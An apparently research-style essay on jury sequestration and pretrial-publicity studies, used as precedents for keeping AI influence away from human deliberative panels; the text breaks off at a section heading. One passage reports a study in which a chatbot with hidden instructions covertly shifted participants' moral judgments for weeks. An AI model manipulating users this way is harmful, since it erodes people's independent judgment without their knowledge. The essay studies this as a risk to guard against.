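# Jury sequestration and pretrial publicity research as precedents for isolating deliberators from AI

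## Why shield deliberators, and the legal terms involved

Jury sequestration is the practice of keeping jurors together under supervision, usually in a hotel, cut off from news, phones and most visitors. American courts use it to protect trials from publicity, though now only rarely. Pretrial publicity is the news, social media posts and talk about a case that potential jurors encounter before the trial starts. Psychologists have tested whether this publicity sways jurors and whether the courts' remedies for it work. Both the practice and the research are relevant to the newer problem of how a group could deliberate without AI influencing its conclusions.

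If people come to rely on AI advisers for large moral and political questions, they will want some check on the advice. One candidate is an AI-free panel, a group that deliberates without AI tools or AI-made material so that others can compare its conclusions with those that people reach with AI help. The comparison is of little use, though, if AI has already shaped what the panel's members think. If the members have spent two years talking politics with a chatbot and the panel then agrees with it, observers cannot tell from the agreement whether the chatbot was right or the members got their views from it.

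### Where the worry comes from

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued that humanity should think for a very long time before it does anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. They call this the long reflection. In an early version, published in Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, MacAskill proposed first bringing the risk of extinction down to almost nothing, then letting perhaps ten billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is of value. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also puts safety before reflection, in the passage that opens the essay *For A Deep Reflection*.

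In another interview, reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined AI systems as assistants that do moral philosophy and give people arguments, while people keep the judgments of right and wrong or hand them over very gradually. He said that telling the machines to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, which wants AI to make most high-stakes decisions once the systems are aligned and well tested. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, proposes building AI tools for decision-making advice and getting them into wide use early. *AI as IA* (2025) describes two designs for a moral adviser, one that works out what follows from the user's own stated values and one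 that asks Socratic questions to make the user think harder. Both could steer the user, since somebody or something has to pick which implications to draw and which questions to ask.

The researcher Wei Dai has argued this for years. Machine-learning systems often go wrong on inputs that are unlike their training data or designed to fool them. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable, so even an "aligned" AI might corrupt them without anyone intending it. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai adds that flattery and plausible-sounding philosophical arguments easily lead people astray. Ord replied there that he had always pictured the long reflection as coming before superintelligence, with help from narrower tools such as Wikipedia and theorem provers, and that he would be wary of giving it a formal structure. An AI-free panel,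 which is a way of checking one set of conclusions against another, is therefore much more modest than a long reflection.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) already makes a comparison of this kind, using four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023 as its benchmark. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced briefing material, argues in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and states its views again. The researchers had 4,088 people chat with one of six AI models, three-quarters of them about policy proposals from those polls and the rest about travel. The policy chats tended to move average opinion the same way the polls did. But the chats did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans as the polls had, a difference the researchers could find only because they had human deliberation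 to compare against.

However, the benchmark goes out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and they expect to need new polls on other questions soon. Three of their four polls date from 2022 or earlier, when few people had ever discussed policy with a chatbot. Researchers running a new poll could not assume the same of their participants.

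The newer experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) has the same gap. One group watches a seven-minute video, another reflects by following written instructions, and a third reflects in a dialogue with an AI system, before all of them join anonymous group discussions. Random assignment should spread past chatbot use evenly over the three groups, so the comparison can isolate what the AI dialogue adds during the experiment, but it cannot measure the effect of anything that all three groups absorbed from AI beforehand.

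### How a jury trial controls information

Before any witness testifies, a court summons a venire, the pool of people from which it will choose the jury. The judge and the lawyers then question the venire to find and remove people who are biased, a process called voir dire. According to the federal courts' guide *Learn About Jury Service*, the judge will typically excuse people who know someone involved in the case, have information about it, or may have strong prejudices about the people or the issues. The lawyers may also strike a certain number of people without giving a reason. The jurors who remain take an oath to decide the case on the evidence.

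From then on the judge gives the jurors instructions, which they must follow. The early ones mostly concern conduct. *When Technology Threatens the Right to an Impartial Jury* (Stuart, 2023) describes model instructions for the federal courts that forbid jurors to discuss the case by text message, blog or social media, or to research it on any device. Under the model, judges repeat these rules at the start and end of every day. The final instructions, known as the charge, follow the closing arguments and set out the law. Miami County, Ohio's *A Look at the Trial Process* explains that jurors must apply that law even if they would prefer a different one.

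In between, the jury hears the evidence in open court. One side's lawyer questions a witness, and then the other side's lawyer cross-examines them. The rules of evidence keep out most hearsay (statements made outside court, offered as proof of what they assert), as well as expert opinions from people who cannot show reliable expertise. After the charge, the jury retires to a private room. Under the Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court's *Steps in a Jury Trial*, jurors with questions may talk to no one outside the room except the judge. They then return with a verdict. If they cannot agree, or if something has gone wrong that the judge cannot repair, the judge declares a mistrial, which ends the trial without a verdict and usually means it has to start again.

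The principle behind shielding jurors is more than a century old. Stuart quotes the Supreme Court's statement that jurors should reach their conclusions "only by evidence and argument in open court". In practice, a verdict must rest on material that both sides had a chance to test. Stuart's first reason is that evidence in court has met some standard of reliability, which an internet post may not have. The second is that a criminal defendant has a constitutional right to confront accusers, but can't use it against an article that a juror read at home.

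Courts have five main tools for dealing with publicity:

- Voir dire removes people whom publicity has already biased, provided that they notice the bias and admit to it.
- Instructions tell jurors to disregard what they have heard and to avoid hearing more. Most judges rely on these, and whether jurors obey is largely up to the jurors.
- A continuance postpones the trial so that the effect of the publicity can fade.
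- A change of venue moves the trial to a place where fewer people know of the case.
- Sequestration cuts the jurors off. A partial version supervises them during the court day, or only while they deliberate, and otherwise lets them go home. Stuart's objections to the full version are the hardship for jurors, the number of people it rules out of serving, and the temptation to rush the verdict in order to leave.

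Kerr (1994), in *Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors*, reviewed research on continuances, extensive voir dire, instructions and jurors' policing of one another during deliberation. With few exceptions, the research cast doubt on the effectiveness of all four. Sequestration was not among the remedies Kerr considered both common and studied.

### Prior exposure and exposure during service

The five tools address two problems. Prior exposure is what a deliberator took in before selection, and exposure during service is what reaches a deliberator from outside between selection and decision. Judges use voir dire, continuances and changes of venue against prior exposure, sequestration against exposure during service, and instructions against both. Isolation can block exposure during service, but it comes too late to prevent prior exposure.

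The murder trial of Samuel Sheppard, an Ohio doctor, is the classic case of prior exposure. In the summer of 1954, Cleveland's newspapers accused him of killing his wife, under headlines such as "Why Isn't Sam Sheppard in Jail?" At voir dire, all but one of the jurors testified that they had read or heard about the case. Sheppard's lawyers asked for a continuance and a change of venue. The judge refused both because the jurors had all said that the coverage would not influence them. The jury convicted Sheppard, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction twelve years later in *Sheppard v. Maxwell*. Clark (1966) wrote for the Court that a judge should postpone a case or move it to another county when prejudicial news is reasonably likely to prevent a fair trial. He added that Sheppard's judge should have raised sequestration without waiting for the lawyers to ask.

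The deciding factor in that ruling was the judge's failure to control the press once the trial had begun. The Court did not hold that pretrial publicity alone had made the trial unfair. The jurors also had plenty of exposure during their service. Two of them admitted to hearing a broadcast claim that a prison inmate had borne Sheppard's child, and the trial court let jurors make telephone calls during their five days of deliberation. The law is fairly relaxed about prior exposure by itself. The Supreme Court had said in 1961 that jurors need not be ignorant of a case if they can set their impressions aside. Whether people can do that is a question for psychologists, and two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) have measured how far publicity shifts verdicts.

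Exposure during service has become harder to prevent since jurors began carrying phones. In February 2022, a federal jury in New York was deliberating on Sarah Palin's defamation suit against *The New York Times* when the judge decided to dismiss the case but let the jury continue to a verdict. News alerts about the dismissal appeared on several jurors' phones. According to Stuart, these jurors had been following the instruction to avoid coverage. The court learned of the alerts only because its law clerk spoke to the jurors after the trial. It refused Palin a new trial, partly because of the jurors' assurances that the news had made no difference.

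AI produces both kinds of exposure. AI-shaped information is anything an AI system wrote, selected, summarised or suggested, even if other people repeat it, so a person can pick it up without using a chatbot. The clearest evidence on prior exposure comes from direct conversations with chatbots. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of certain acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to push high ratings down and low ratings up. The high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and the low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both shifts persisted two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. A participant who joined a panel at that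 point would have brought the altered judgments along, and sequestration would not have prevented this.

This study is small and has some weaknesses. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time, although Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. Their evidence that participants did not notice the persuasion is indirect, because it rests on people rating the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one as equally likeable and convincing. The study also shows what a chatbot can do when it is instructed to persuade, which may be much more than ordinary use does. The DeliberationBench results are a better guide to ordinary use because those models had no instruction to persuade. About 44% of the people who discussed policy with them said that their views had changed. Hewitt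 and colleagues also found no significant overall difference between the six models in their effect on opinion. If that holds more widely, choosing panellists who use different chatbots would not make the influence cancel out.

Exposure during service could happen when a panellist goes home between sessions and asks a chatbot to summarise the arguments so far. The policy chats in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment lasted ten minutes on average, so even a coffee break would be long enough. Some jurors have already consulted chatbots during a trial.

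### Why researchers use mock juries

Real juries provide poor evidence of how much outside information affects verdicts. They deliberate in secret, and the law protects that secrecy afterwards. Stuart explains that under Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b), jurors may testify about whether outside information reached them, but the court may not ask how it affected their verdict. The judge must instead estimate how the information would probably affect a typical juror. Real trials also happen only once, so nobody can rerun the Sheppard trial with jurors who had never seen a Cleveland newspaper.

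Mock-jury experiments supply the missing comparison by randomly assigning participants, often students or people eligible for jury service, to see either damaging news coverage of a case or neutral material. Everyone then reads or watches the same trial and gives a verdict, either alone or after a group deliberation that the researchers can record. Because assignment is random, researchers can attribute a difference in conviction rates to the publicity if it is larger than chance would produce. To test a remedy, such as a judge's instruction or a delay of some days between the news and the trial, they add it for some participants and see whether the difference shrinks.

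Mock-jury experiments have obvious weaknesses. The jurors know that nobody will go to prison, their trial may last an hour where a real one takes weeks, and they read a few articles in a laboratory rather than months of front-page coverage. Kerr adds that research of this kind cannot prove that publicity will bias any particular trial, a limit that better experiments would not remove. This is a serious drawback for a defendant, but it matters less to someone designing an AI-free panel, who mainly needs to know how well a safeguard works on average.

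## New York's compulsory jury sequestration and its repeal

For more than a century New York had the strictest sequestration rule in the United States. If a criminal jury had not reached a verdict by the end of the day, the jurors spent the night in a hotel under guard. In 1995 the state began letting some of those juries go home, and its court system collected figures on what happened. In 2001 the legislature repealed the rule entirely. No other change in sequestration law comes as close to a large field test, but the figures don't show whether jurors who go home reach different conclusions, which is what a designer of an AI-free panel would most want to know.

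### The English rule

New York inherited its rule from England. *Early Colorado Justice and the Straying Jury* quotes William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, who wrote that judges kept jurors "without meat, drink, fire, or candle" until they all agreed. The rule was partly meant to keep outsiders away. An 1858 newspaper article in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, describes an usher who had to let nobody speak to the jurors and deprive them of food, drink and warmth. Courts used hunger and cold to force agreement, and sometimes a particular verdict, not to control information. When a London jury refused to convict the Quaker William Penn in 1670, the court locked the jurors up for days, fined them when they acquitted him, and imprisoned them when they would not pay.

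Conditions for jurors improved in the nineteenth century. According to murdermap's *Jury Go Home* (2011), a short history on a website about London homicides, an act of 1870 gave judges some discretion over how they kept a jury, and the Manchester Hotel reserved a room for jurors from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Jurors in a misdemeanour trial could go home at night, but a felony jury still had to stay together from oath to verdict.

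By 1897 the distinction had become absurd, because some misdemeanours were graver than some felonies. In a House of Lords debate that May, recorded in Hansard, Lord Coleridge complained that courts could not begin a trivial felony case in the afternoon in case it ran overnight. The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Russell, cited the trial of the man who had claimed to be the missing heir to the Tichborne baronetcy. Prosecutors had luckily charged him with a misdemeanour. If they had charged him with a felony, the court would have had to keep the jurors from their homes and businesses for 50 days or more, which Russell thought impossible. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Halsbury, still wanted a fixed rule for murder. He feared that a rich defendant would pay to have the jurors shadowed in order to get a hung jury, and he thought it invidious for a judge to release one jury and confine another.

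Halsbury got the exception he wanted in the *Juries Detention Act, 1897*, which is published in the Irish Statute Book. The act let judges send juries home during felony trials, except those for murder, treason and treason felony, until the jurors began to consider their verdict. According to murdermap, section 35 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1948* let jurors separate during trials. The 1897 act already allowed this for most crimes, so the 1948 act presumably extended it to the rest.

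Deliberating juries had to wait much longer to be allowed to separate. In 1985 a minister told Parliament that the government had no plans to release them (Hansard, 1985). Three years later the Attorney-General told a member that the number of nights juries had spent in hotels, and what they had cost, could be found only "at disproportionate cost" (Hansard, 1988). Section 43 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 finally let a court release a jury before or after it retired. In February 1995 an Old Bailey jury in a murder trial became the first to go home during deliberations. It convicted both defendants the next day, one of murder and the other of manslaughter.

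Supervising jurors in a hotel keeps outsiders away from them, but it does not stop the jurors from finding improper material of their own. In November 1994 England's Court of Appeal set aside a murder conviction because some jurors had held a seance at their hotel and claimed to have contacted the victim, according to *R v Stephen Young* (1994), a case note from the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association.

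### New York's law before 1995

American courts began with the same rule. In *Lester v. Stanley* (1808), a judge of the Circuit Court for the District of Connecticut remarked that he had heard of Connecticut juries separating in the middle of a case. The common law required jurors to stay together, and the court would set aside a verdict from a jury that had separated. Most states later left the decision to the trial judge. According to Welty's *Jury Sequestration*, North Carolina's statute gives the judge this discretion, and appeals against a refusal rarely succeed. In one capital case from the 1980s, the judge refused a request for sequestration from both the prosecution and the defence, and the state supreme court upheld the refusal because the danger from publicity was speculative.

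New York kept the rule compulsory. The court system's *Continuing Jury Reform in New York State* (2001) describes it as the only state that required sequestration of deliberating juries in every criminal case. Other accounts limit the requirement to violent felonies, which was true only after the legislature narrowed it in 1995. Trial judge Jo Ann Ferdinand's opinion in *People v. Marte-Nuesi* (Ferdinand, 1995) includes the text of the change. Before July 1995, a court officer had to keep any deliberating jury together unless the defendant waived the requirement. New York's highest court had allowed such waivers because the requirement was "entirely statutory" and gave the defendant no common-law right.

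The rule applied only once deliberation had begun. During the trial, which might take weeks, jurors normally went home each evening with an instruction to avoid the news. In the case before Ferdinand, the trial began on a Thursday and the jury retired the following Tuesday, so the jurors had probably spent a weekend at home before deliberating. The state paid to block exposure only for the last night or two of jury service, and the rule did not address exposure before service began.

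By one estimate, New York sequestered about 12,000 jurors a year. *Five Years of Jury Reform* (Vitullo-Martin, Maxey and Cesarini, 2000), a study for the Vera Institute of Justice, gives the 1994 budget as $4 million for 1,400 juries, or nearly 17,000 people if every jury had twelve members. More than 80% of the money was for New York City. The budget works out to about $2,900 per jury, which paid for food, lodging and overtime for the court officers who stood guard.

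The overtime gave the officers a reason to defend the rule, and Vitullo-Martin and colleagues report that their union fiercely opposed any change. Vitullo-Martin and colleagues also argue that compulsory sequestration made juries less representative, since women, disabled people and members of some religions were especially likely to ask to be excused. For a panel meant to stand in for the public, this is a more serious problem than the hotel bill, because a panel drawn only from people who can leave home for several nights may reach different conclusions than a representative one, with or without AI. Vitullo-Martin and colleagues wrote that nobody had ever shown the practice to be effective in New York.

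### The trial of the new rule, 1995 to 1997

In 1993 the state's chief judge, Judith Kaye, appointed a 30-member task force on juries called the Jury Project. Its 1994 report recommended leaving sequestration to the trial judge. The legislature agreed to try this in some cases. From July 5, 1995, a judge who had heard from both sides could let a deliberating jury go home for up to 24 hours, or longer over a weekend or holiday. Sequestration remained mandatory if any charge before the jury was a class A felony (the most serious class, which includes murder) or a class B or C violent felony, though the defendant could waive it.

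The law was temporary, and it required the court system to study its effects. The resulting analysis, dated March 1997, covered July 1995 to February 1997. During those months, deliberating juries separated in 688 criminal cases, and one separation resulted in a mistrial. Juries that went home deliberated for about as long as those that stayed together.

The state saved $1.85 million on food, lodging and overtime, or about $2,700 for each jury that separated, close to the cost per jury implied by the 1994 budget. The court system also calculated that the change had spared nearly 6,000 people a stay in a hotel, which comes to roughly $310 a head. (New York tries misdemeanours before six jurors, which may be why 688 juries contained fewer than 6,000 people.)

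These savings averaged about $1.1 million a year over twenty months, a little over a quarter of the $4 million budgeted in 1994. The change spared about 3,600 jurors a year, less than a third of the usual estimate of 12,000. Most sequestration therefore probably continued during the trial period, mainly in the serious cases that the legislature had left under the old rule.

### Whether going home changed verdicts

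With one mistrial in 688 cases, the underlying rate was probably below 1%, even allowing for chance. This is good evidence that sending jurors home seldom causes problems that end a trial, such as a juror failing to return or reporting that someone approached them.

The figures on separated juries are much weaker evidence about bias. Suppose a juror's brother-in-law mentioned over dinner that the defendant had a criminal record, and the juror didn't tell the court. If the jury reached a verdict, the case would be counted as a successful separation. The same would happen if a juror read about the case in a newspaper left on a train. Even obedient jurors may not report what reaches them, as the news alerts in the Palin case showed. Research on a phone, which hardly any juror could have done in 1996, is even harder to detect.

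Judges also chose which juries to release. In *People v. Marte-Nuesi*, the defendant faced a weapons charge serious enough to fall under the old rule, and he offered to waive sequestration over the prosecution's objection. Before accepting, Ferdinand established that the news media had not reported the case and that nobody had accused the defendant's family of trying to contact the jurors. She then told the jurors not to discuss the case, visit the scene or follow any news about it, and sent them home. They convicted him the next day. If other judges were as careful, the 688 juries came disproportionately from cases with little press coverage and little risk of interference, so their record is evidence that separation is fairly safe in cases a judge has already found to be low-risk.

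Similar deliberation times also don't rule out that sequestration hurries jurors. The juries still sent to hotels were mostly trying murders and violent felonies, which may need longer discussion, so they could have been rushing and still taken as long as the other juries. The comparison also covers only juries that deliberated overnight, so it misses any that settled on a verdict in the evening to avoid a night in a hotel.

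A better design would have randomly assigned every eligible case, before deliberation began, to have its jurors sent either to a hotel or home if they had no verdict by evening. Random assignment would have prevented judges from choosing which juries to sequester. Assigning cases before deliberation would have ensured that the comparison included juries that rushed to a verdict to avoid the hotel. Researchers could then have compared conviction rates and, after the verdict, asked jurors in confidence what they had seen or heard outside court.

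A difference in conviction rates would show that going home changed verdicts, but not that outside information was the reason, since sequestration might also change votes by making jurors tired or resentful. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to check whether the difference was larger in cases with heavy press coverage, especially of evidence the judge had excluded. They would have to include notorious cases, which judges would be least willing to assign at random.

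The experiment would also have needed more juries. If about 70% of juries convict, researchers would need 688 juries, half sent to hotels and half sent home, to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in conviction rates. To have the same chance of detecting a five-point difference, they would need about 2,500 juries, or some six years of cases at the rate New York was releasing juries. A defendant might have objected to random assignment, but a statute rather than a constitutional right required sequestration, so the legislature could perhaps have authorised it.

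The court system's study still served its purpose. Legislators wanted to know whether the state could stop paying for hotels without wrecking trials, and the study found that it could. For an AI-free panel, though, a small, unnoticed shift can spoil the comparison even if every session runs smoothly. New York's figures show that people can go home overnight without much visible disruption, but they don't rule out such a shift.

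### Full repeal in 2001

After the 1997 analysis, the legislature extended the new rule to June 1999. By April 1999, the court system had counted over 14,000 people spared sequestration and nearly $3.5 million saved since 1995. The legislature extended the rule again, to April 2001. The court system wanted to go further and let judges decide in every case whether to sequester the jury.

Meanwhile, the old rule caused problems in the cases where it survived. In October 2000, with tourists filling New York City's hotels and the Yankees playing the Mets in the World Series, a Bronx judge found that the usual hotels had no rooms for a deliberating jury, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. The jurors would have spent three nights and two days in lodgings some distance away, unable to deliberate. Both defendants refused to waive sequestration, but the judge, after considering a mistrial,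 sent the jurors home for the weekend.

The legislature ended compulsory sequestration in 2001, in a law that the New York State Archives list as *This bill relates to jury deliberations; repealer* (2001). The state first had to reach a deal with the court officers' union, which did not want its members to lose their overtime. Under the deal, officers would get time-and-a-half for other trial work, such as escorting jurors to bus stations at night.

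The repeal extended to the murder and violent felony trials that the legislature had excluded from the experiment. The court system had little evidence about letting jurors separate during deliberations in those trials, except from cases in which the defendant had waived the rule. Press coverage and intimidation are also most likely in those trials. Lawmakers applied a result from low-risk juries to high-risk ones and relied on judges to sequester the juries that needed it.

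The present rule, in FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Criminal Procedure Law*, allows a judge with good cause to suspend deliberations until the close of business on the third day, or for longer if the defendant consents. Before each break, the judge must repeat the warnings about conduct and tell the jurors not to resume deliberating until all twelve are back in the room.

### How common sequestration is now

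Nobody appears to keep a national count, and published estimates differ widely. Tom Munsterman, who directed the Center for Jury Studies at the National Center for State Courts, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that he would be surprised if American courts sequestered 100 juries a year out of 150,000 trials, or one in 1,500. Yet New York alone had budgeted for 1,400 sequestered juries the year before. Munsterman would have known about New York, so he was probably thinking of juries isolated for a whole trial rather than for a night or two at the end.

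At the opposite extreme, a 2008 article by Paula Hannaford-Agor on notorious trials put sequestration at 24% of all trials and also at 24% of high-profile ones. Welty, who came across the article, could not recall a single sequestered jury in North Carolina and wondered whether the study had used an exceptionally broad definition. It almost certainly had. A quarter of 150,000 trials would be more than 36,000 juries a year, and at New York's prices their hotel stays would cost over $100 million. It would also be very odd if judges sent jurors to hotels no more often in famous cases than in ordinary ones. The two rates make more sense if the 24% includes partial sequestration, which a court might order routinely whatever the publicity.

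Full sequestration is rare, partly because it is expensive. Welty cites an estimate of $360,000 for the jury in Casey Anthony's 2011 murder trial in Florida, and a figure of nearly $3 million for the jury that tried O. J. Simpson. The Simpson figure is three-quarters of what New York had budgeted for sequestration in a year. Los Angeles County had not sequestered a jury since Simpson's when Michael Jackson's doctor came to trial in 2011. Partial sequestration is much cheaper and evidently much more common, though the 24% figure is too uncertain to establish how common.

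A few states still require sequestration for the most serious charges. Missouri judges must sequester the jury in first-degree murder trials where the state seeks the death penalty, according to *Ian's Legal Fact of the Week 2/8/16* (Pilarczyk, 2016).

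## The Simpson jury and the partial sequestration used today

New York usually confined its juries for a night or two. The jury that tried O. J. Simpson, a retired football star accused of murdering his former wife, Nicole Brown Simpson, and her friend Ronald Goldman, lived in a Los Angeles hotel from January 11 to October 3, 1995. The Los Angeles Times counted this as 266 days in *The Simpson Verdicts*, including both the first and the last. This is the best-known example of what long isolation does to jurors, and much of the argument against full sequestration rests on it, though it involved only one jury in a very unusual trial.

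### The arguments before Judge Ito

Simpson's lawyers at first opposed sequestration. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Despite Perks, Sequestration Is a Gilded Cage, Jurors Say* (1995), they feared that jurors would rush to a verdict to get out of the hotel, and that groups such as parents of young children would ask to be excused. They also suggested that jurors might warm to the prosecution if government officials pampered them. The lawyers changed their minds as a pretrial hearing on Simpson's alleged violence approached, and joined the prosecution in asking for a sequestered jury. Judge Lance Ito could have ordered sequestration without either side's consent.

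Ito was worried about the press, which had published many details of the case, and of Simpson's stormy marriage, that the jury might never hear in court. According to The Moscow Times' *O.J. Jury Sequestered*, he told the 24 jurors and alternates (reserves who hear the whole trial in case a juror has to leave) that events of the previous few weeks had made sequestration necessary. He expected it to last about six months.

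By then the coverage had been running for seven months. The jurors had followed at least some of it, and sequestration came too late to prevent the impressions it left. Law&Crime, a legal news site, reproduces short descriptions of the twelve people who gave the verdict. Two had been shocked to hear that Simpson was a suspect. One called the freeway chase before his arrest "stupid", and another found the recordings of Nicole Brown Simpson's emergency calls frightening.

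### Life in the hotel

Before the jurors arrived, deputies removed the televisions, radios and telephones from their rooms. A dozen deputies guarded the group around the clock and could open their mail. Jurors could not lock their doors or go for a walk alone, and they could talk on the phone only while a deputy listened. They ate cafeteria-style, without alcohol, and shared two television sets that showed only court-approved films. When they moved in, officials were still discussing how to arrange visits from spouses and families. Treats included supervised trips to places like Universal Studios.

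In April, Ito replaced three of the deputies who guarded the jury. The next day, most of the jurors protested the change by refusing to leave the hotel until he talked to them. He said he would talk to them only in court, and at least 13 of them came there dressed partly or entirely in black. The protest suggests how much the three deputies had come to matter to jurors who saw almost nobody else.

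Ito also kept losing jurors. A&E (2025) describes one who worked for Hertz, the car rental company that Simpson had advertised, one who had allegedly bet on the outcome, and one who told Ito, "I can't take it anymore." Only the last clearly left because of sequestration. A&E reports that four of the original twelve jurors remained at the end, but the list that Law&Crime reproduces marks only four of the final twelve as former alternates, which would leave eight originals. Either way, Ito had to replace at least a third of the jury, which he could do because he had seated one alternate for every juror.

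Published figures for the cost of sequestering the Simpson jury range from about half a million dollars to nearly $3 million. The lowest, $518,000, was a forecast from January 1995. It equals the cost of hotel rooms and meals for 24 people for 180 days, so it left out the guards. By the end of April the county had spent $1.1 million on the jury, more than half of it on deputies' pay and benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Climbing Costs*. The Los Angeles Times' *County's Costs in Simpson Trial Reach $7.1 Million, Official Says* gives the best later figure, $2.1 million up to July 31, with some of July's bills still missing. At that rate, about $10,400 a day, the full 265 days would have cost about $2.8 million, nearly a thousand times what New York paid per jury. The "nearly $3 million" that Welty quotes is therefore about right, and the $2 million in Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Should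 Juries Be Sequestered More Often in Australia?* is probably a total from before the trial ended.

### Stress and resentment

Simpson juror Lionel Cryer told the Los Angeles Times that sequestration had made him "stir-crazy". He needed hospital treatment for high blood pressure during the trial. Afterwards he could not say whether it was better to isolate a jury and get a quick result like this one, or to let jurors go home and accept the risks.

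Jurors from earlier trials had similar complaints. Carolyn Walters was forewoman in the 1993 trial of two men accused of beating Reginald Denny, a truck driver, during the Los Angeles riots. She spent two weeks in a Hilton and compared it to a prison. Another juror in the same trial ran screaming down the corridor because she could not talk privately with her boyfriend. William Zamora, who sat on the jury that convicted the cult leader Charles Manson, wrote to his judge that sequestered jurors brood on things that would not normally occupy them for a tenth of a second.

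These are anecdotes, and reporters tend to look for the jurors with the best stories. The National Center for State Courts' *Through the Eyes of the Juror* (1998) has better data on stress in general. It draws on information from more than 1,300 judges, jurors and people who reported for jury duty but were never chosen. About a third of those who reported for duty said it had caused them some stress, though few experienced clinical stress. The share reporting some stress was 86% among 37 jurors in death penalty cases and 25% among 432 people who were never chosen. Stress was higher in longer trials and those with more serious charges.

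The center is surely right to name sequestration as one source of stress. But judges mostly sequester juries in long trials about terrible crimes, which upset jurors anyway. A survey can show that these jurors have nightmares, but not whether sequestration or evidence such as autopsy photographs caused them. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare sequestered and unsequestered jurors in similar trials.

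Going home can also be hard on jurors, who are still barred from discussing the case. One told the center's researchers how hard it was to keep crying and not be able to tell the family why. In 1989 a jury in Orange County tried Randy Kraft, who was accused of torturing and killing 16 young men. One juror said it had been difficult to go home and act like a normal person. The foreman said that moving into a hotel for deliberations made things "a lot easier on people".

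Like the Denny jury, the Kraft jury spent about two weeks in its hotel, but under much looser rules. Its members could make private phone calls, close their doors when they had guests, and watch television without a marshal holding the remote control. Two juries are too few to prove anything, and the cases differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that people find the constant monitoring hard to bear, not just the time away. The center's researchers found that jurors often described a lack of predictability and control when discussing their stress. After the Simpson trial, the center planned to advise judges to let jurors help write their own sequestration rules.

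Looser rules protect jurors less from outside information. Nobody listened to the Kraft jurors' phone calls, for example. But strict rules can also fail if jurors resent them enough. Tom Munsterman of the National Center for State Courts described a sequestered jury that built a television antenna out of a coat hanger to watch forbidden programmes. Even jurors who obey the rules can learn something from censorship. Walters received newspapers with every article about her trial cut out, and she judged how much attention the case was getting from the size of the holes.

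There is almost no evidence on whether resentment changes verdicts, only theories. Critics of sequestration have suggested that angry jurors punish one of the parties. Simpson's lawyers thought free hotel stays would favour the prosecution, and other critics have made a similar argument about jurors' daily contact with court officers. Sydney Criminal Lawyers report the opposite view, that jurors who live under curfew come to sympathise with a defendant who may go to prison. Together these theories could explain any verdict, so the Simpson acquittal does not support either.

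### Pressure to finish

The prosecution and defence called 126 witnesses and presented 857 exhibits, but the jury deliberated for less than four hours. Neil Vidmar, a jury researcher at Duke University, told the Los Angeles Times that he did not see how the jurors could have evaluated both sides properly in that time. Ito delayed reading the verdicts, so the jurors spent another night in the hotel. Cryer said the jurors were crushed because they were so eager to get home.

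The jurors did not necessarily rush. A jury that finds one serious flaw in the prosecution's case does not have to discuss every exhibit, and these jurors had already had almost nine months to think. Munsterman also believed that they had in effect begun deliberating long before, without breaking the rule against discussing the case, because people who live together learn to read one another's reactions. If a juror came back from a day of the coroner's evidence, raised their eyes and asked how many more days of this there would be, the others would know what that juror thought of it.

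Judge Cecil Mills, a former supervising judge of the Los Angeles County Superior Court, did not believe that sequestration would make jurors vote against their real views. He may be right about most of them. The more plausible danger is that a juror with a half-formed doubt drops it to avoid another night away. New York's figures on deliberation times cover stays of only a night or two, so they are not evidence of how jurors behave after 265 nights.

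The risk is greater for an AI-free panel than these arguments about verdicts suggest. A jury only has to announce a result, but people comparing a panel's conclusions with those reached with AI help will also want to see its reasoning, including the objections members raised and how others answered them. A panel that agrees in four hours because everyone wants to go home could reach the right answer and still leave little reasoning to compare.

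### Who can leave home for months

Long sequestration also narrows the range of people on a jury before the trial begins. People with small children, sick parents or a business to run have good reason to ask the judge to excuse them, and a judge who refuses may end up with a distracted juror. In *Separation and Sequestration of Deliberating Juries in Criminal Trials*, the New York court system's analysis of its partial reform, Lippman reports that people who could not stay overnight for family or religious reasons were now able to serve, and concludes that juries became more representative. Letting jurors go home does remove that reason for excluding people, but it is harder to say how much this changes the make-up of a jury.

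The Simpson jury is a poor guide to who is missing from sequestered juries. Of the twelve jurors who gave the verdict, three worked for the post office and two were retired, which fits the idea that long trials select people whose income does not depend on turning up to work. But ten of the twelve were women, and the Vera Institute's study of New York had found women especially likely to ask to be excused. The lawyers' choices and Ito's dismissals also shaped the final twelve, so we cannot infer from their backgrounds whom sequestration kept off the jury. A better test would compare people a judge excused for hardship with the rest of the venire.

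A panel designer could run that test cheaply by inviting a random sample of people, describing the isolation to some and an ordinary schedule to the others, and comparing who accepts. For an AI-free panel, the designer should also compare how much those who accept in each group use AI. Someone who runs a small business with the help of several AI agents may find it much harder to be away for three months than someone who hardly uses a computer. Strict isolation would then select for people with little AI exposure, which would make the panel differ from the public in age, work and probably politics. Any of these could explain a difference in its conclusions.

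### Whether isolation helps jurors talk

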